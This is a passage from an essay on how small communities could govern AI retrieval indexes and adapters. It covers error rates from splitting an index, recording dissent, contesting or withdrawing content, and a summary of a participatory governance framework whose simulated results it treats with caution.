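| One balanced index, w = 0.9 | 26% | 26% |
| Two indexes, w = 0.9 | 17% | 35% |
| Two indexes, w = 0.7 | 31% | 45% |

Splitting the index reduces the average error from 10 percentage points to 6 if the texts keep their weight. But if the smaller archives contain so little text that the weight falls to 0.7, the average error rises to 18 points, and both groups get worse advice than before. A small community may do better with one index that records its members' disagreements.

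An editor could record dissent by attaching a note to the passages on presents, saying that about one host in five opens them immediately and which hosts tend to do so. The note would need evidence, such as a survey of members, or it would only be the editor's opinion. Adding a few dissenting columns would not be enough, because a model may give too much weight to those that agree with its default.

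Access to outside sources would help the guest from Chicago and anyone who wants to compare customs. But outside passages could dominate the answer, as a single passage supporting a model's memory often did in the experiments on facts. It would be safer for the model to answer from the community's index first and then, if the user asks, write a second, labeled answer from another community's index. This requires an extra query but leaves the first answer unaffected.

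Members also need a way to contest what the index contains. Mushkani distinguishes having a voice from having a right to decide. Consultation lets people speak, while a right of appeal obliges a named person to respond, and a veto can stop a release. A columnist who no longer wants to speak for the community should be able to withdraw. Removing their work from an index is simple, but removing it from a system like FlexOlmo could mean retraining a whole module.

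In *A Participatory Governance Framework for Culturally Adaptive LLM Personalization*, Mukamakuza and Kato (2026) propose a system in which each community has its own document store and adapter on top of a shared model. Community panels define the norms, a technical committee runs the system, and an ethics board enforces safeguards. Those involved can reject datasets or order retraining. The paper reports that community satisfaction rose from 52% to 87%, but the scenarios were simulated and one of the charts is labeled hypothetical, so this result isn't evidence that the system works.

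The design also does not fully separate the communities. It keeps their document stores separate but combines their adapters, weighting each by its community's participation and data quality, and sends the combined signals back to everyone. A community with many active members could therefore influence how the model serves a small one.

All of these arrangements depend on people continuing to take part. Mushkani warns that consultation becomes a burden when communities do the work unpaid, and CIP's groups lost interest in their models soon after writing the rules. If most members stop taking part in a panel, those who remain may be the ones with the strongest views about the tradition or the most to gain from controlling it. Paying members, limiting their terms and reserving places for younger women would reduce that risk, though someone would still have to decide who is eligible.
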